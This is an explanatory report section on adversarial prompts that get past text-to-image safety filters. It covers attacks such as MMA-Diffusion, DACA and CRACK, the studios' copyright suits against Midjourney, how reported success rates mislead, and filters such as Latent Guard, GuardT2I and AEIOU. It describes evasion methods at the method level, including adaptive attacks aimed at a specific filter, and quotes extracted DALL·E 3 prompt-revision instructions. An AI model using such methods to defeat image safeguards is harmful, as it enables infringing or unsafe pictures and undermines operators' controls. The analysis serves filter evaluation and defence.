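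MMA-Diffusion searches for a string that avoids listed words but has nearly the same embedding as the target prompt. In a 2023 test, Yang and colleagues used it to target notable people without including their names. All of these prompts passed Midjourney's filter, but only 48.57% produced the intended content. The most common failure was a picture of an associated person. For example, prompts aimed at Joe Biden often produced pictures of Barack Obama. Captions describe the two men in many of the same words, so a string close to one in embedding space is probably close to the other.

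The 48.57% figure is less exact than it looks, because Yang and colleagues list 50 prompts on this theme and no whole number out of 50 gives that percentage. It does match 17 out of 35.

Yang and colleagues concluded that Midjourney had no defence at the time against pictures of real individuals, so the 100% bypass rate does not show that the attack defeated a filter. If they are right, leaving out the names did not help the attack and lost it about half of the intended pictures.

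DALL·E 3's instructions for revising prompts included rules about real people. Outsiders had extracted these instructions from the service by 2024, and a paper by He and colleagues reproduces them, with the caution that the wording may not be exact. For a real person, the language model was to keep the gender and physique but change a few details to hide the identity, even if the user had misspelled the name. It was also to replace titles that could identify the person, for example by writing "politician" instead of "president". With these instructions and the service's other checks in place, only 0.7% of the indirect prompts in OpenAI's test produced a public figure.

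The same instructions allowed the language model to name an artist only if the artist's latest work dated from before 1912. For more recent artists, it had to replace the name with three adjectives describing the style, an artistic movement or period, and the artist's main medium. This rule deliberately let much of the style through, and a sufficiently distinctive set of adjectives could work as an indirect prompt for the artist. These instructions are evidence only of OpenAI's past practice.

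Instead of describing a face, a user can upload a reference photograph and ask for "this person" in a new scene. A filter that searches the text for names won't find one. This also works for private individuals, whom an image model couldn't draw from any description because it never learned their faces.

### Accidental reproduction and deliberate evasion

The formal definition of an adversarial prompt doesn't mention intent. If a service blocks "Mario", any prompt that passes the filter and produces him is adversarial relative to the blocked one, whether the user typed it after being refused the name or typed the same words wanting a plumber but no particular character.

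Checking an image for Mario doesn't require knowing whether the user meant to evade the filter, but intent does matter when an operator decides whether to suspend an account. A single generic prompt is weak evidence of evasion. The evidence is stronger when a user is refused a name and then describes the character's cap, moustache and clothes, although the user may sincerely think a description is allowed.

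The keyword results don't show how often users generate a character by accident, because He and colleagues selected words that were likely to evoke one. Ordinary users don't choose their words that way. Estimating the accident rate would require sampling real prompts that mention no character and counting how many of the resulting images contain one.

He et al. warn that even users who generate a character unintentionally may be liable. They also cite a case in which a Chinese court held an image service liable for generating Ultraman, a Japanese television hero.

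### The film studios' suits against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in a federal court in California in June 2025. Most of the examples in their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) pair a prompt that names a character, such as Darth Vader, with a picture of that character. But the studios also allege that Midjourney can produce a picture of a character without being given the name. According to *The Media Empire Strikes Back*, by the law firm Sterne Kessler, one of the studios' examples is a picture of a copyrighted character made from the prompt "Superhero fight scene".

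Warner Bros. Discovery filed its own suit that September, alleging in its *Complaint* (2025) that the prompt "classic comic book superhero battle" produced Superman, Batman and the Flash. Judge John Kronstadt approved consolidating the two cases in November 2025, according to PacerMonitor's docket for *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v Midjourney, Inc*.

If the allegations are correct, Midjourney also drew the characters when users named them, so there was no name filter for these generic prompts to evade. The examples illustrate accidental reproduction, or at least reproduction that the user didn't specify. The plaintiffs chose them for a lawsuit, and they don't establish how often a generic prompt has this result.

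Generic prompts matter to the question of who is responsible for a picture. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* reports that Midjourney said in its August 2025 answer that it creates works from scratch in response to users' prompts, using patterns learned in training. Midjourney added that it can't actively police tens of millions of users and relies on notices from copyright owners. Blaming the user is plausible if they typed "Superman", but harder if they asked only for superheroes and the model supplied Superman.

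In its broader defence, Midjourney argues that copyright law "does not confer absolute control" over the use of protected works and that training on them is fair use, according to Cyprus Mail's *Warner Bros sues Midjourney over AI use of copyrighted characters* (2025). Fair use is an American legal doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

The studios argue that Midjourney could easily prevent the pictures, since it already has technical measures against violence and nudity. They propose rejecting prompts that request their characters and screening the finished pictures. Warner Bros. Discovery also proposes leaving its works out of the training data. Rejecting names is simple, but it would not stop a prompt for a superhero battle that names no character. Screening could catch the resulting pictures, but it would make some errors. GPT-4V, the best judge that He and colleagues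 tried in 2024, disagreed with people on more than one picture in six. Removing the works from the training data addresses the cause, but an existing model would need retraining, and developers would have to find pictures of the characters throughout the data, including fan art.

Warner Bros. Discovery also alleges that Midjourney briefly refused to animate many pictures of the studio's characters after launching video generation. In August 2025 Midjourney announced a change to its video moderation that would mean "fewer blocked jobs". Warner Bros. Discovery argues that the refusals prove Midjourney could recognize the characters and knew the pictures were infringing. The refusals are better evidence that Midjourney could recognize the characters than that it knew the pictures were infringing, because a company may block a picture as a precaution without accepting that it is illegal.

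Evidence about the cause may come from the training data. In September 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved a protocol that requires Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers and experts a complete copy of the pictures and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), the copy must include captions, metadata and any embeddings that Midjourney has kept. The experts could use the captions to count the ordinary words that accompany each character, much as He and colleagues did with LAION.

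The studios accuse Midjourney of direct infringement for making and distributing the pictures itself. They also argue that if the court considers subscribers the direct infringers, Midjourney is still liable because it can control what they request, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In July 2026 Midjourney asked the court to reject the claim of contributory infringement, which concerns its responsibility for what users do, relying on a March Supreme Court decision that limited the liability of internet providers. Midjourney argued that the studios had not alleged that it actively encouraged infringement (MLex, *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims*, 2026). The studios replied that the decision still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement (Moreno, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*,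 2026).

At a hearing on 23 November 2026, the judge signalled, without ruling, that he was inclined to let the studios pursue their theory that Midjourney encouraged users to make infringing pictures. Clough (2026) reports in *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit* that the judge questioned whether the court could settle a dispute about Midjourney's public image gallery from the written claims alone. Generic prompts probably matter less to this theory than to the direct infringement claim, because giving users a character they didn't request is different from encouraging them to infringe.

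The same studios have also sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. In May 2026 a federal court in California refused to dismiss their claims of direct and secondary infringement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026). The court found it plausible that MiniMax had infringed copyright both in training and by generating "near perfect likenesses" of the characters, as Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) reports. The court assumed the allegations were true, as courts do at this stage, so the studios still have to prove them.

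## What reported success rates show

DACA, an attack that has a language model describe a forbidden scene element by element, succeeded 94.5% of the time in one test and 2.4% in another. Deng and Chen, who developed it, mainly reported how often hosted services accepted its prompts. Three later studies tested it alongside other attacks. Jin, Weng and colleagues included it in an independent benchmark and had people check the results (*JailbreakDiffBench*, 2025). Sheng, Sun and colleagues used language models to rebuild eleven published attacks from the papers and any available code (*PIXJAIL*, 2026). Wen, Zhang and colleagues compared DACA with their own new attack, CRACK (*Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks*, 2026).

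| Study | Generator | Filters | What counts | DACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and Chen | DALL·E 3 | The service's own | Prompt accepted | 74.8% |
| Jin and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Language model and image classifier | Both filters passed | 57.00% |
| Jin and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Language model and image classifier | Both passed, picture harmful | 8.25% |
| Sheng and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Copied from an earlier test | Success with one try | 28.3% |
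| Sheng and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Same for all attacks | Filter passed, picture harmful | 94.5% |
| Sheng and colleagues | GPT-image-2 | Same for all attacks | Filter passed, picture harmful | 2.4% |
| Wen and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Text classifier and built-in checker | Both passed, picture unsafe | 3.60% |
| Wen and colleagues | DALL·E 3 | The service's own | Filters passed, picture unsafe | 15.01% |

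All of these figures could be correct. Sheng and colleagues got both 28.3% and 94.5% with the same generator and their own rebuilt version of DACA, so the 66-point difference must come from the prompts, the filters, the judging or the settings.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

A paper's abstract could report any of four rates for the same experiment. Suppose researchers write ten adversarial prompts for each of 20 target prompts, 200 in all. The service accepts 60 of them, and 12 of those produce the forbidden picture, covering eight different targets. The bypass rate is 30%, the success rate is 6% among all prompts and 20% among accepted ones, and the attack succeeded at least once for 40% of the targets.

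Attacks can rank differently depending on whether success means passing the filters or producing a harmful picture. Jin and colleagues sent 400 forbidden requests through each attack to seven open generators, using GPT-4o-mini to screen the prompts and a classifier to screen the pictures. DACA's prompts passed both filters 54% to 59% of the time, about seven times as often as SneakyPrompt's. But only 5% to 8% of DACA's prompts produced a harmful picture, compared with 7% to 8% of SneakyPrompt's, and SneakyPrompt did at least as well on six of the seven generators. Every SneakyPrompt prompt that passed the filters also counted as a success, probably because its search rejects pictures that don't resemble the target.

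*GenBreak* (2025), an attack presented at CVPR 2026, trains a language model to write prompts that both pass the filters and produce harmful pictures, because earlier methods, according to its CVPR abstract, struggled to do both. The paper therefore reports two rates for its tests on three hosted services, how often prompts passed the filters and how often they passed and also produced a harmful picture.

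A success rate also needs a baseline, since some forbidden requests pass a filter without any attack. Jiang and colleagues compared attack prompts with the plain requests and found that MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell made prompts easier for a text classifier to catch.

### The prompts in the test

Wen and colleagues used three common prompt collections. NSFW-200 contains 200 prompts that ChatGPT wrote for SneakyPrompt, and Jin and colleagues' annotators classed all of them as sexual. UnsafeDiff covers violence, gore and discrimination. I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts) contains real users' prompts on a wider range of subjects. DACA succeeded with 3.60% of the I2P prompts and 34.12% of the UnsafeDiff prompts, against the same text classifier and with the same judge.

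I2P also contains fewer harmful prompts than its name suggests. Jin and colleagues had people relabel its 4,703 prompts. The relabelers judged 36.3% safe or irrelevant and assigned another 35.1% to copyright, a category missing from the original labels. They labeled only 2.6% as sexual content, compared with 17.7% in the original labels.

An attack that succeeded with every harmful prompt in I2P and no others would score 63.7% on the whole collection, but CRACK scored up to 99.30%. Wen and colleagues may have used only a selection of the prompts, or the rewriting may have added harm that the user's prompt didn't contain. The judge may also have flagged harmless pictures as harmful.

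### Automatic judges and human raters

Researchers can't look at every picture, so most rely on a classifier. Q16 and MHSC both use a picture's CLIP embedding. Q16 classifies a picture as inappropriate or not, while MHSC checks separately for sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content. NudeNet detects only nudity.

Jin and colleagues tested Q16, a multi-headed detector of the MHSC type and GPT-4o on 11,439 generated pictures that people had labelled.

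| Judge | Unsafe pictures caught | Harmless pictures wrongly flagged | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 40.95% | 6.35% | 68.59% |
| Multi-headed detector | 53.52% | 4.18% | 75.71% |
| GPT-4o | 86.43% | 2.90% | 92.03% |

If s is the true share of unsafe pictures, t the share of them that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless pictures that it flags, the reported share is

r = t·s + f·(1 − s)

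Given its error rates, Q16 would flag 24% of the pictures in a test where half were unsafe, and 6% in a test where none were. If 10% were unsafe, it would flag 9.8%, which looks accurate, but more than half of the flagged pictures would be harmless.

These error rates don't apply to every test. Wen and colleagues report Q16 rates above 90%, which would be impossible if Q16 caught only 41% of the unsafe pictures in their test. Jin and colleagues' unsafe pictures came from prompts on many subjects, including disinformation, which a classifier may be unable to recognize from the picture alone. Researchers who want to correct for a judge's errors need to have people label a sample of their own pictures.

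NudeNet wasn't part of that comparison. Wen and colleagues used it only for NSFW-200 and used Q16 for the other two sets, so an attack's lower score on NSFW-200 could be due to either the prompts or the classifier.

Human checks can also be incomplete. Jin and colleagues had annotators verify the successes that GPT-4o counted in their attack tests, and the checks changed no success rate by more than half a percentage point, or two prompts in 400. The human-verified rate was never higher than GPT-4o's in any of the 35 combinations of attack and generator. This would be expected if the annotators reviewed only the pictures that GPT-4o had flagged, because they could then correct its false alarms but not find the harmful pictures it missed.

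### When the judge resembles the filter

A judge that makes the same mistakes as the filter will miss successful attacks. Suppose an attack makes a generator draw 100 forbidden pictures of cats, and the service's image filter catches 80. The true success rate is 20%. A judge that also recognizes 80% of cats, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the filter's, would find about 16 of the remaining 20. A judge identical to the filter would find none, so the measured success rate would be zero.

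Wen and colleagues' tests carry some risk of overlapping mistakes, because Q16 works from CLIP embeddings, as do Stable Diffusion's own checker and one of the added image filters. Jin and colleagues also used related models, but GPT-4o judged pictures and the smaller GPT-4o-mini filtered text, so the models' mistakes probably overlap less.

The success rate reported in GenBreak may instead be too high, because the paper used the same evaluator to reward prompts during training and to score them in the test. Such training favors any prompt that raises the evaluator's score, including prompts that produce images the evaluator wrongly rates as harmful. A different evaluator would be needed to measure any inflation.

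### What FID and CLIP scores miss

FID, which several of these studies use to compare the attack's pictures with real unsafe ones, summarizes each collection by the average and the spread of features that an image-recognition network extracts:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ is a collection's average and Σ is its covariance matrix, which describes the spread. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. For example, averages of 3 and 5 with standard deviations of 1 and 2 give 4 + 1 = 5.

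FID cannot identify which pictures succeeded. It is also sensitive to style, so cartoons may score far from photographs even when both show the same forbidden scenes. Finally, it requires a suitable reference collection. Wen and colleagues had only real adult pictures to compare with, so they computed FID only for NSFW-200.

Sheng and colleagues require each picture to have a CLIP score of at least 0.26 in tests where it must match the request. That threshold is only slightly below the average scores for SneakyPrompt's pictures (0.267 to 0.289) and for pictures from the unfiltered generator (0.298).

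The score also depends on which text the picture is compared with. Wen and colleagues define their score as the similarity between the picture and the adversarial prompt, not the target prompt. If an attack changed a request for a sleeping cat into one for a loaf of bread, a good picture of bread would score highly.

Such scores may not reflect what a viewer sees, even when they are computed with the right text. Jin and colleagues measured how well the pictures matched the forbidden requests by using BLIP, another model that compares pictures and text, and by asking GPT-4o. On all seven generators, GPT-4o rated MMA-Diffusion's pictures the best match among the five attacks, while BLIP gave them the second-lowest score.

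### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, at least one will succeed 40% of the time in ten attempts and 92% of the time in fifty. A service that stops 95% of attempts could therefore still fail against almost anyone who tries fifty times.

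Repeated tries raised measured success rates less than they would have if each try were independent. With one picture per prompt, 67.54% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Four independent tries would have raised this to 98.9%, but the actual figure was 83.37%. On Midjourney, about 32% of its prompts succeeded. At that rate, ten independent tries would succeed on 98% of targets, but Yang and colleagues reported 83.33%.

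The main reason is that some requests are much easier than others. Suppose half of an attacker's requests succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 5%, but ten attempts at each request would succeed on only 33% of them, and fifty on just under 50%, which is the limit. Putting the average into the formula gives too high a result whenever the chances differ between requests.

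Repeated attempts also go through the same filter, so resubmitting a prompt that a word list or text classifier has blocked is useless. Repetition helps only if something varies between attempts, such as the image's starting noise or the prompt's wording.

Rewording a prompt gives an attacker another chance to succeed, though filters can make that chance small. Wen and colleagues generated 10,000 random paraphrases of NSFW-200 prompts and counted those that passed the filters and still produced a matching picture. The share was 12.3% with a text filter, 2.7% with an image filter added, and 0.4% with a third filter that compared the text and picture. At 0.4%, an attacker would need an average of 250 random paraphrases for one success, and 100 independent tries would have a 33% chance of at least one success.

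The formula does not account for attackers who learn from refusals or services that suspend accounts after repeated refusals. Learning raises the chance of eventual success because later attempts are more likely to work than earlier ones. Suspension lowers it by ending the sequence early.

### Older attacks under common filters

CRACK uses three copies of a language model. One rewrites the prompt, one estimates which type of filter blocked it, and one scores the result. CRACK learns from the scores which kinds of rewriting work. Wen and colleagues' comparison of CRACK with older attacks is more useful here than CRACK's success rates alone. They ran every attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its built-in checker and one additional filter, and then on DALL·E 3.

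The table gives the results for I2P. A new prompt counts as a success if it passes every filter and Q16 rates the picture unsafe. The re-use columns show how often previously successful prompts succeeded again.

| Added filter | SneakyPrompt, new | Re-used | DACA, new | Re-used | MMA-Diffusion, new | Re-used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.36% | 96.01% | 16.36% | 83.16% | 63.23% | 93.01% |
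| Text classifier | 61.23% | 90.36% | 3.60% | 90.31% | 61.23% | 88.63% |
| Image classifier | 92.13% | 86.13% | 34.63% | 34.56% | 70.16% | 33.12% |
| Classifier on CLIP image embeddings | 80.35% | 66.32% | 25.63% | 23.12% | 60.15% | 45.63% |
| Text-image classifier | 46.64% | 59.36% | 30.03% | 55.63% | 12.01% | 33.01% |
| DALL·E 3's own filters | 25.69% | 11.23% | 15.01% | 8.63% | 21.03% | 12.36% |

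Which attack works best depends on the filter. MMA-Diffusion succeeded more often than SneakyPrompt against the word list, equally often against the text classifier, and less often than even DACA against the text-image classifier. DACA's fluent sentences got past GPT-4o-mini more than half the time in Jin and colleagues' tests, but DACA did worst against the text classifier, so readable wording evidently doesn't help against every filter that checks text.

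An attack can have a high re-use rate even if it rarely succeeds. DACA's re-use rate against the text classifier is 90.31%, but this applies only to the 3.60% of prompts that had worked before. If both figures come from the same prompts, about 3% of the original prompts worked twice. On DALL·E 3, the same calculation gives about 1% for DACA and 3% for SneakyPrompt.

DACA's developers, Deng and Chen, reported that DALL·E 3 accepted 74.8% of new prompts and 78% to 98% of selected prompts sent again. Wen and colleagues found much lower success rates on DALL·E 3, with about 15% of new prompts succeeding on each of the three prompt sets and 5% to 9% of successful prompts working again. Part of the gap is because Wen and colleagues counted a prompt as successful only if it produced an unsafe picture, which Deng and Chen didn't require. The target prompts also differed, and OpenAI may have changed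 its filters between the two studies.

Wen and colleagues ran the older attacks themselves and had an interest in beating them. They also chose two of CRACK's settings using the NSFW-200 prompts and the text-image classifier, then used that same combination in part of the comparison. CRACK's reported six queries appear to be evaluations by two of its own language models, whereas SneakyPrompt's 39.96 are queries to the image generator. Two of CRACK's results differ by exactly ten points between the text and the table. The figures for the older attacks may be correct, but an independent group should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on the margins.

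### Repeating a published result

Sheng and colleagues tried to reproduce eleven attacks under their original conditions and reported an average error of 2.1%, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in that average. The absolute difference between the reproduced and published success rates averaged 3.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.7. The largest gap was for R2A, an attack without public code, which had a published success rate of 90% and a reproduced rate of 73.9%.

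Even this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. When a result missed the published figure by more than a set tolerance, the program rebuilt the attack and the test, and kept the new version if its result was at least as close to that figure as the old one. This is a sensible way to find coding errors, but it also favors results that agree with the original paper, even if that paper was wrong.

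A reproduced success rate may also be close to the published one even if the two measure different things. For Perception-guided Jailbreak on Stable Diffusion XL, Sheng and colleagues list a published success rate of 100% and a reproduced rate of 92.8%. The 100% appears to be the share of prompts that the generator accepted in Huang and colleagues' tests, and it accepted every prompt from every attack they tried.

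Under a common protocol, the eleven attacks succeeded between 49.7% and 96.7% of the time on three open versions of Stable Diffusion. On GPT-image-2, each succeeded less than 4% of the time, and three, including SneakyPrompt, scored 0.0%. Li and colleagues had reported 26.67% to 40.00% for their own attack on the same model, but they counted the best of four pictures and used different judges. Still, the much lower rates on GPT-image-2 under the common protocol are a reason not to apply results from open generators to a hosted one.

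Tests on hosted services also tend to be small, because each query costs money and may put the account at risk. If Li and colleagues' 26.67% means 12 successes in 45 prompts, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 41%. GenBreak used 100 prompts for each method and category, with one attempt each, so a measured rate of 50% could reflect a true rate of about 40% to 60%. Even if none of 100 prompts succeeds, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

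A larger sample doesn't help if the service changes. An operator can update a word list, a classifier or the instructions for a language model without changing the product's name, so two studies of "DALL·E 3" may have tested different filters. Zheng and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.72% for SneakyPrompt on DALL·E 3, with eight pictures per prompt, while Wen and colleagues measured between 21% and 26%. The prompts and judges also differed, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from changes to the service.

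Resending the same prompts to a service at intervals would separate these causes. Ba and colleagues retested Midjourney after a new version came out and found that the risk from their prompts had fallen. A repeat test should also include plain forbidden requests and harmless ones, because a drop in successful attacks could mean only that the service was refusing more requests of every kind. Sheng and colleagues' system makes such comparisons easier by storing the prompts, pictures, settings and verdicts of each run, but on a closed service it can record that a request failed but not which filter stopped it.

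Wen and colleagues published their results after OpenAI's deadline for developers to stop using DALL·E 3.

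## Defences against adversarial prompts and what they cost

A filter misses some forbidden requests and blocks some harmless ones. The share of harmless requests it blocks is its false-positive rate. An operator can nearly always catch more forbidden requests by making the filter stricter, but this also raises the false-positive rate, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate beside it. Filters also take time and computing power, and some need far more than others.

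### Rejecting meaningless text

The simplest defence against stray tokens is to reject any prompt whose perplexity, a measure of how improbable its wording is, exceeds a set limit, whatever the prompt's subject. This works best against MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell. It is less certain to work against SneakyPrompt, which changes only a word or two of an ordinary sentence.

Fluent prompts, such as those JailFuzzer generates, bypass the limit. The attack in *Unified Prompt Attack Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* (2025) is designed to produce natural text for the same reason.

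A strict limit would also block honest users. Many people write prompts for image generators as strings of style words or include names from fantasy novels, and a language model trained on ordinary prose assigns a low probability to both.

### Latent Guard: a word list for meanings

A word list that bans "cat" misses "tabby". Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, keep the list but compare meanings instead of spellings. Their filter takes the output of the generator's own text encoder and passes it through a small extra network. For each concept c on the list, the network gives more weight to the words in the prompt p that relate to c, and computes an embedding h(p, c). The filter blocks the prompt if

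cos(h(c), h(p, c)) > t for at least one concept c

where h(c) is the embedding of the concept and t is a threshold. In a long prompt about a tabby in a crowded market, the network would give most weight to "tabby" when it checks for "cat", so the market wouldn't dilute the result.

Liu and colleagues trained the network on pairs of sentences written by a language model. One sentence in each pair contains a forbidden concept, and the other is nearly the same but harmless. Training moves the first closer to the concept and the second away from it. Without the harmless sentences, the filter was only a little better than chance at recognizing synonyms.

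The table shows how many prompts each filter classified correctly. Half of the prompts were harmless, so a filter that accepted everything would score 50%.

| Filter | Listed word | Synonym | Adversarial string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 80.5% | 54.9% | 58.7% |
| Language model with 7 billion parameters | 74.7% | 76.4% | 86.7% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 82.9% |

The word list made mistakes even when the prompt contained a listed word, probably because it also matched strings inside longer words. For example, blocking "cat" this way also blocks "education".

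Latent Guard did almost as well on 145 concepts absent from its training as on those it was trained on, so an operator can add a concept to its list without retraining. But it depends on that list being complete. When Liu and colleagues removed half of the concepts, its accuracy on a separate collection of prompts fell from 79.4% to 60.0%.

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, an accuracy of 86.8% still means that the miss rate and the false-positive rate add up to 26.4%. The test also favoured Latent Guard, because the program that wrote the adversarial strings matched the embedding of the forbidden sentence, and Latent Guard works from that embedding. A prompt for a look-alike, such as a paper lantern in place of a banned moon, has a different embedding and may pass.

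### GuardT2I: translating the embedding back into words

Several of the researchers behind MMA-Diffusion also built a defence against it. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GuardT2I*, trained a language model to turn the text encoder's output back into a sentence. If someone submits a string of fragments that makes the generator draw a sleeping cat, the translation should mention a sleeping cat. The filter then makes two checks:

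1. It searches the translation for forbidden words, using a list of 25.
2. It compares the translation with the original prompt and blocks the prompt if the two differ too much.

A harmless prompt comes back almost unchanged. A request for a white teddy bear in a birthday hat, for example, returned word for word.

The second check, the comparison, accounts for most of GuardT2I's accuracy. Yang and colleagues measured how often each check would rate a random adversarial prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one, where guessing gives 50%. The word list alone reached 59.65%, the comparison alone 94.60%, and both together 95.58%. GuardT2I therefore mainly detects that a prompt is disguised. A metaphor or a look-alike may leave no mismatch to detect, because its wording is fluent and agrees with the encoder's output.

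The results for different kinds of prompts fit this explanation. Yang and colleagues set each filter to catch 95% of the adversarial prompts and counted how many harmless prompts it also blocked.

| Prompts | GuardT2I | OpenAI's Moderation API |
|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 6.50% | 4.40% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 6.59% | 40.20% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.35% | 0.70% |
| P4D, an automated attack | 41.67% | 25.42% |
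| I2P, written by people | 34.96% | 59.09% |
| I2P, sexual prompts only | 25.50% | 35.50% |
| Average | 19.26% | 27.55% |

GuardT2I's advantage over other defences is largest against MMA-Diffusion, an attack created by the same developers. Even GuardT2I had to block a quarter to a third of harmless requests to catch 95% of the adversarial prompts written by people.

### AEIOU and a re-test of eight filters

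Latent Guard and GuardT2I both work from the encoder's final output, where the forbidden part of a prompt is mixed with the rest. *AEIOU* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses earlier measurements from the encoder's attention heads, small units that each combine information from the prompt in a different way. For each head, training finds the direction that best separates forbidden prompts from harmless ones. The filter then scores a new prompt by how far its values extend in each head's direction, averaged over all heads.

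Wang and colleagues compared AEIOU with eight other filters on one collection of more than 35,000 prompts.

| Filter | Forbidden prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 29.76% | 0.10% | 1,288 ms |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 47.61% | 1.18% | 923 ms |
| AWS Comprehend | 47.02% | 7.30% | 286 ms |
| Aliyun Text Moderation | 17.36% | 0.23% | 99 ms |
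| NSFW-text-classifier | 73.25% | 35.34% | 9 ms |
| Detoxify | 54.32% | 17.78% | 25 ms |
| Latent Guard | 50.21% | 14.03% | 168 ms |
| GuardT2I | 71.02% | 7.79% | 352 ms |
| AEIOU | 98.33% | 0.85% | 0.64 ms |

AEIOU leads by a very wide margin on a test that favours it. The harmless prompts were photograph captions, and Wang and colleagues had removed any that contained a sensitive word. About half of the forbidden prompts came from I2P, a collection of real users' prompts. People who relabelled I2P for Jin and colleagues judged 36.3% of it safe or irrelevant. AEIOU flagged more than 96% of I2P, so it must have flagged at least about nine in ten of the prompts they judged safe or irrelevant.

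AEIOU may therefore have partly learned to tell photograph captions from prompts written for image generators. If so, its false-positive rate on a real service would be far above 0.85%. The same flaw makes the commercial filters look worse than they are. OpenAI's tool flagged at most 6% of the I2P prompts, but 61% to 70% of the prompts from five automated attacks.

The re-test is still useful for comparing attacks. Latent Guard caught 77.53% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts but only 24.27% of SneakyPrompt's, so its good result on adversarial strings in its developers' own test doesn't extend to every kind.

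### DiffGuard: a small classifier trained on prompts

An operator can also train an ordinary text classifier on prompts for image generators. The classifier needs no access to the text encoder, so it can serve several generators. For *DiffGuard*, El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues (2024) trained three small language models of 67 to 125 million parameters as classifiers. They used about 250,000 texts, including picture captions, insulting comments and descriptions of film scenes from parental guides.

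The results depended heavily on punctuation and capital letters. On one test set, the smallest classifier blocked 45.4% of the harmless prompts when they were written as users would type them. When El Khader and colleagues removed capitals, digits and punctuation, it blocked only 2.2%. For the medium-sized classifier, the same change cut the share of harmless prompts blocked from 52.2% to zero, but raised the share of forbidden prompts missed from 2.1% to 20.1%. Both classifiers had evidently learned to respond to the form of a text as well as its subject.

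El Khader and colleagues describe this as a test against SneakyPrompt, but the example they print is a plainly worded sexual request with no substitute words. The test may therefore show only how well DiffGuard recognizes undisguised requests. Their test on MMA-Diffusion's strings does use adversarial prompts, and most versions of DiffGuard missed at most 3% of them.

### Language models as moderators

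A large language model can apply a written policy, handle negation and recognize many rewordings without special training. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the language model was better at classifying adversarial strings than plain requests, probably because it flagged gibberish as suspicious. The language model took 0.383 seconds per prompt, while Latent Guard added about a millisecond.

Attackers also use language models, and OptJail used one to get nearly all its prompts past GPT-4.1. Metaphors are another problem because a moderator that refused every prompt that might have a hidden meaning would refuse many poetic prompts too.

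### Checking the picture and the whole conversation

An image checker isn't affected by the wording of a prompt, so it can block an unsafe picture even when the prompt used a metaphor or a look-alike to get past every text filter. Older checkers compare a picture with a few fixed concepts. A vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together, can judge a picture against a written policy and can often read any words in it. In Jin and colleagues' test, GPT-4o caught 86.43% of unsafe pictures and wrongly flagged 2.90% of harmless ones, while the older classifier Q16 caught 40.95% of unsafe pictures.

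The main drawback of an image checker is that the generator has already spent time making any picture it rejects. In Yang and colleagues' measurements, Stable Diffusion took 17.8 seconds to make a picture, and its built-in checker took 0.13 seconds to examine it. GuardT2I took 0.06 seconds and can run while the generator is working, so it adds no delay for honest users, and the service can stop generating a forbidden picture soon after starting.

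Checking a whole conversation defends against requests that users split across several turns, as in the Chain-of-Jailbreak attack. These checks require more computation as the conversation grows. If a service rechecks every message at each turn, a conversation of ten messages requires 55 message checks instead of ten. An operator can reduce this work by keeping a running summary, but the summary may omit the detail that makes the final picture forbidden.

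### Training on prompts that got through

In adversarial training, developers collect prompts that deceive a filter and add them to its training data. How much this helps depends on the prompts they choose. Wang and colleagues trained one version of the AEIOU filter with prompts from published attacks and one without. The first caught 98.33% of forbidden prompts and the second 98.29%, so the published attacks barely improved detection.

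Wang and colleagues then attacked AEIOU with a version of MMA-Diffusion adapted to this filter. The attack produced an unsafe picture for 31% of 100 target prompts, as scored by an automatic judge. They added 25 of the successful prompts to the training data and gave each 50 times the usual weight, and the attack's success rate then fell to 7%. This suggests that an operator gains more from a few prompts that beat its own filter than from large collections of old attacks, but it doesn't show that the improvement extends to other kinds of attack.

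### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of the detection rates above come from prompts that someone had written before the filter existed. An attacker who knows about the filter can aim at it directly. Yang and colleagues tested GuardT2I in this way by giving MMA-Diffusion a second goal:

L = (1 − α) · L_picture + α · L_filter

The first term is low when the prompt's embedding is close to that of the forbidden request, and the second is low when GuardT2I detects nothing suspicious. The weight α balances the two terms. With α at 0.2, 33% of the prompts passed the filter and 36% of those produced an unsafe picture, so the attack succeeded 12% of the time. With α at 0.8, 71% passed, but only 12.67% of those produced an unsafe picture, for a success rate of 9%. The best balance gave a success rate of 16%, and doubling the length of the search raised the highest rate to 24%.

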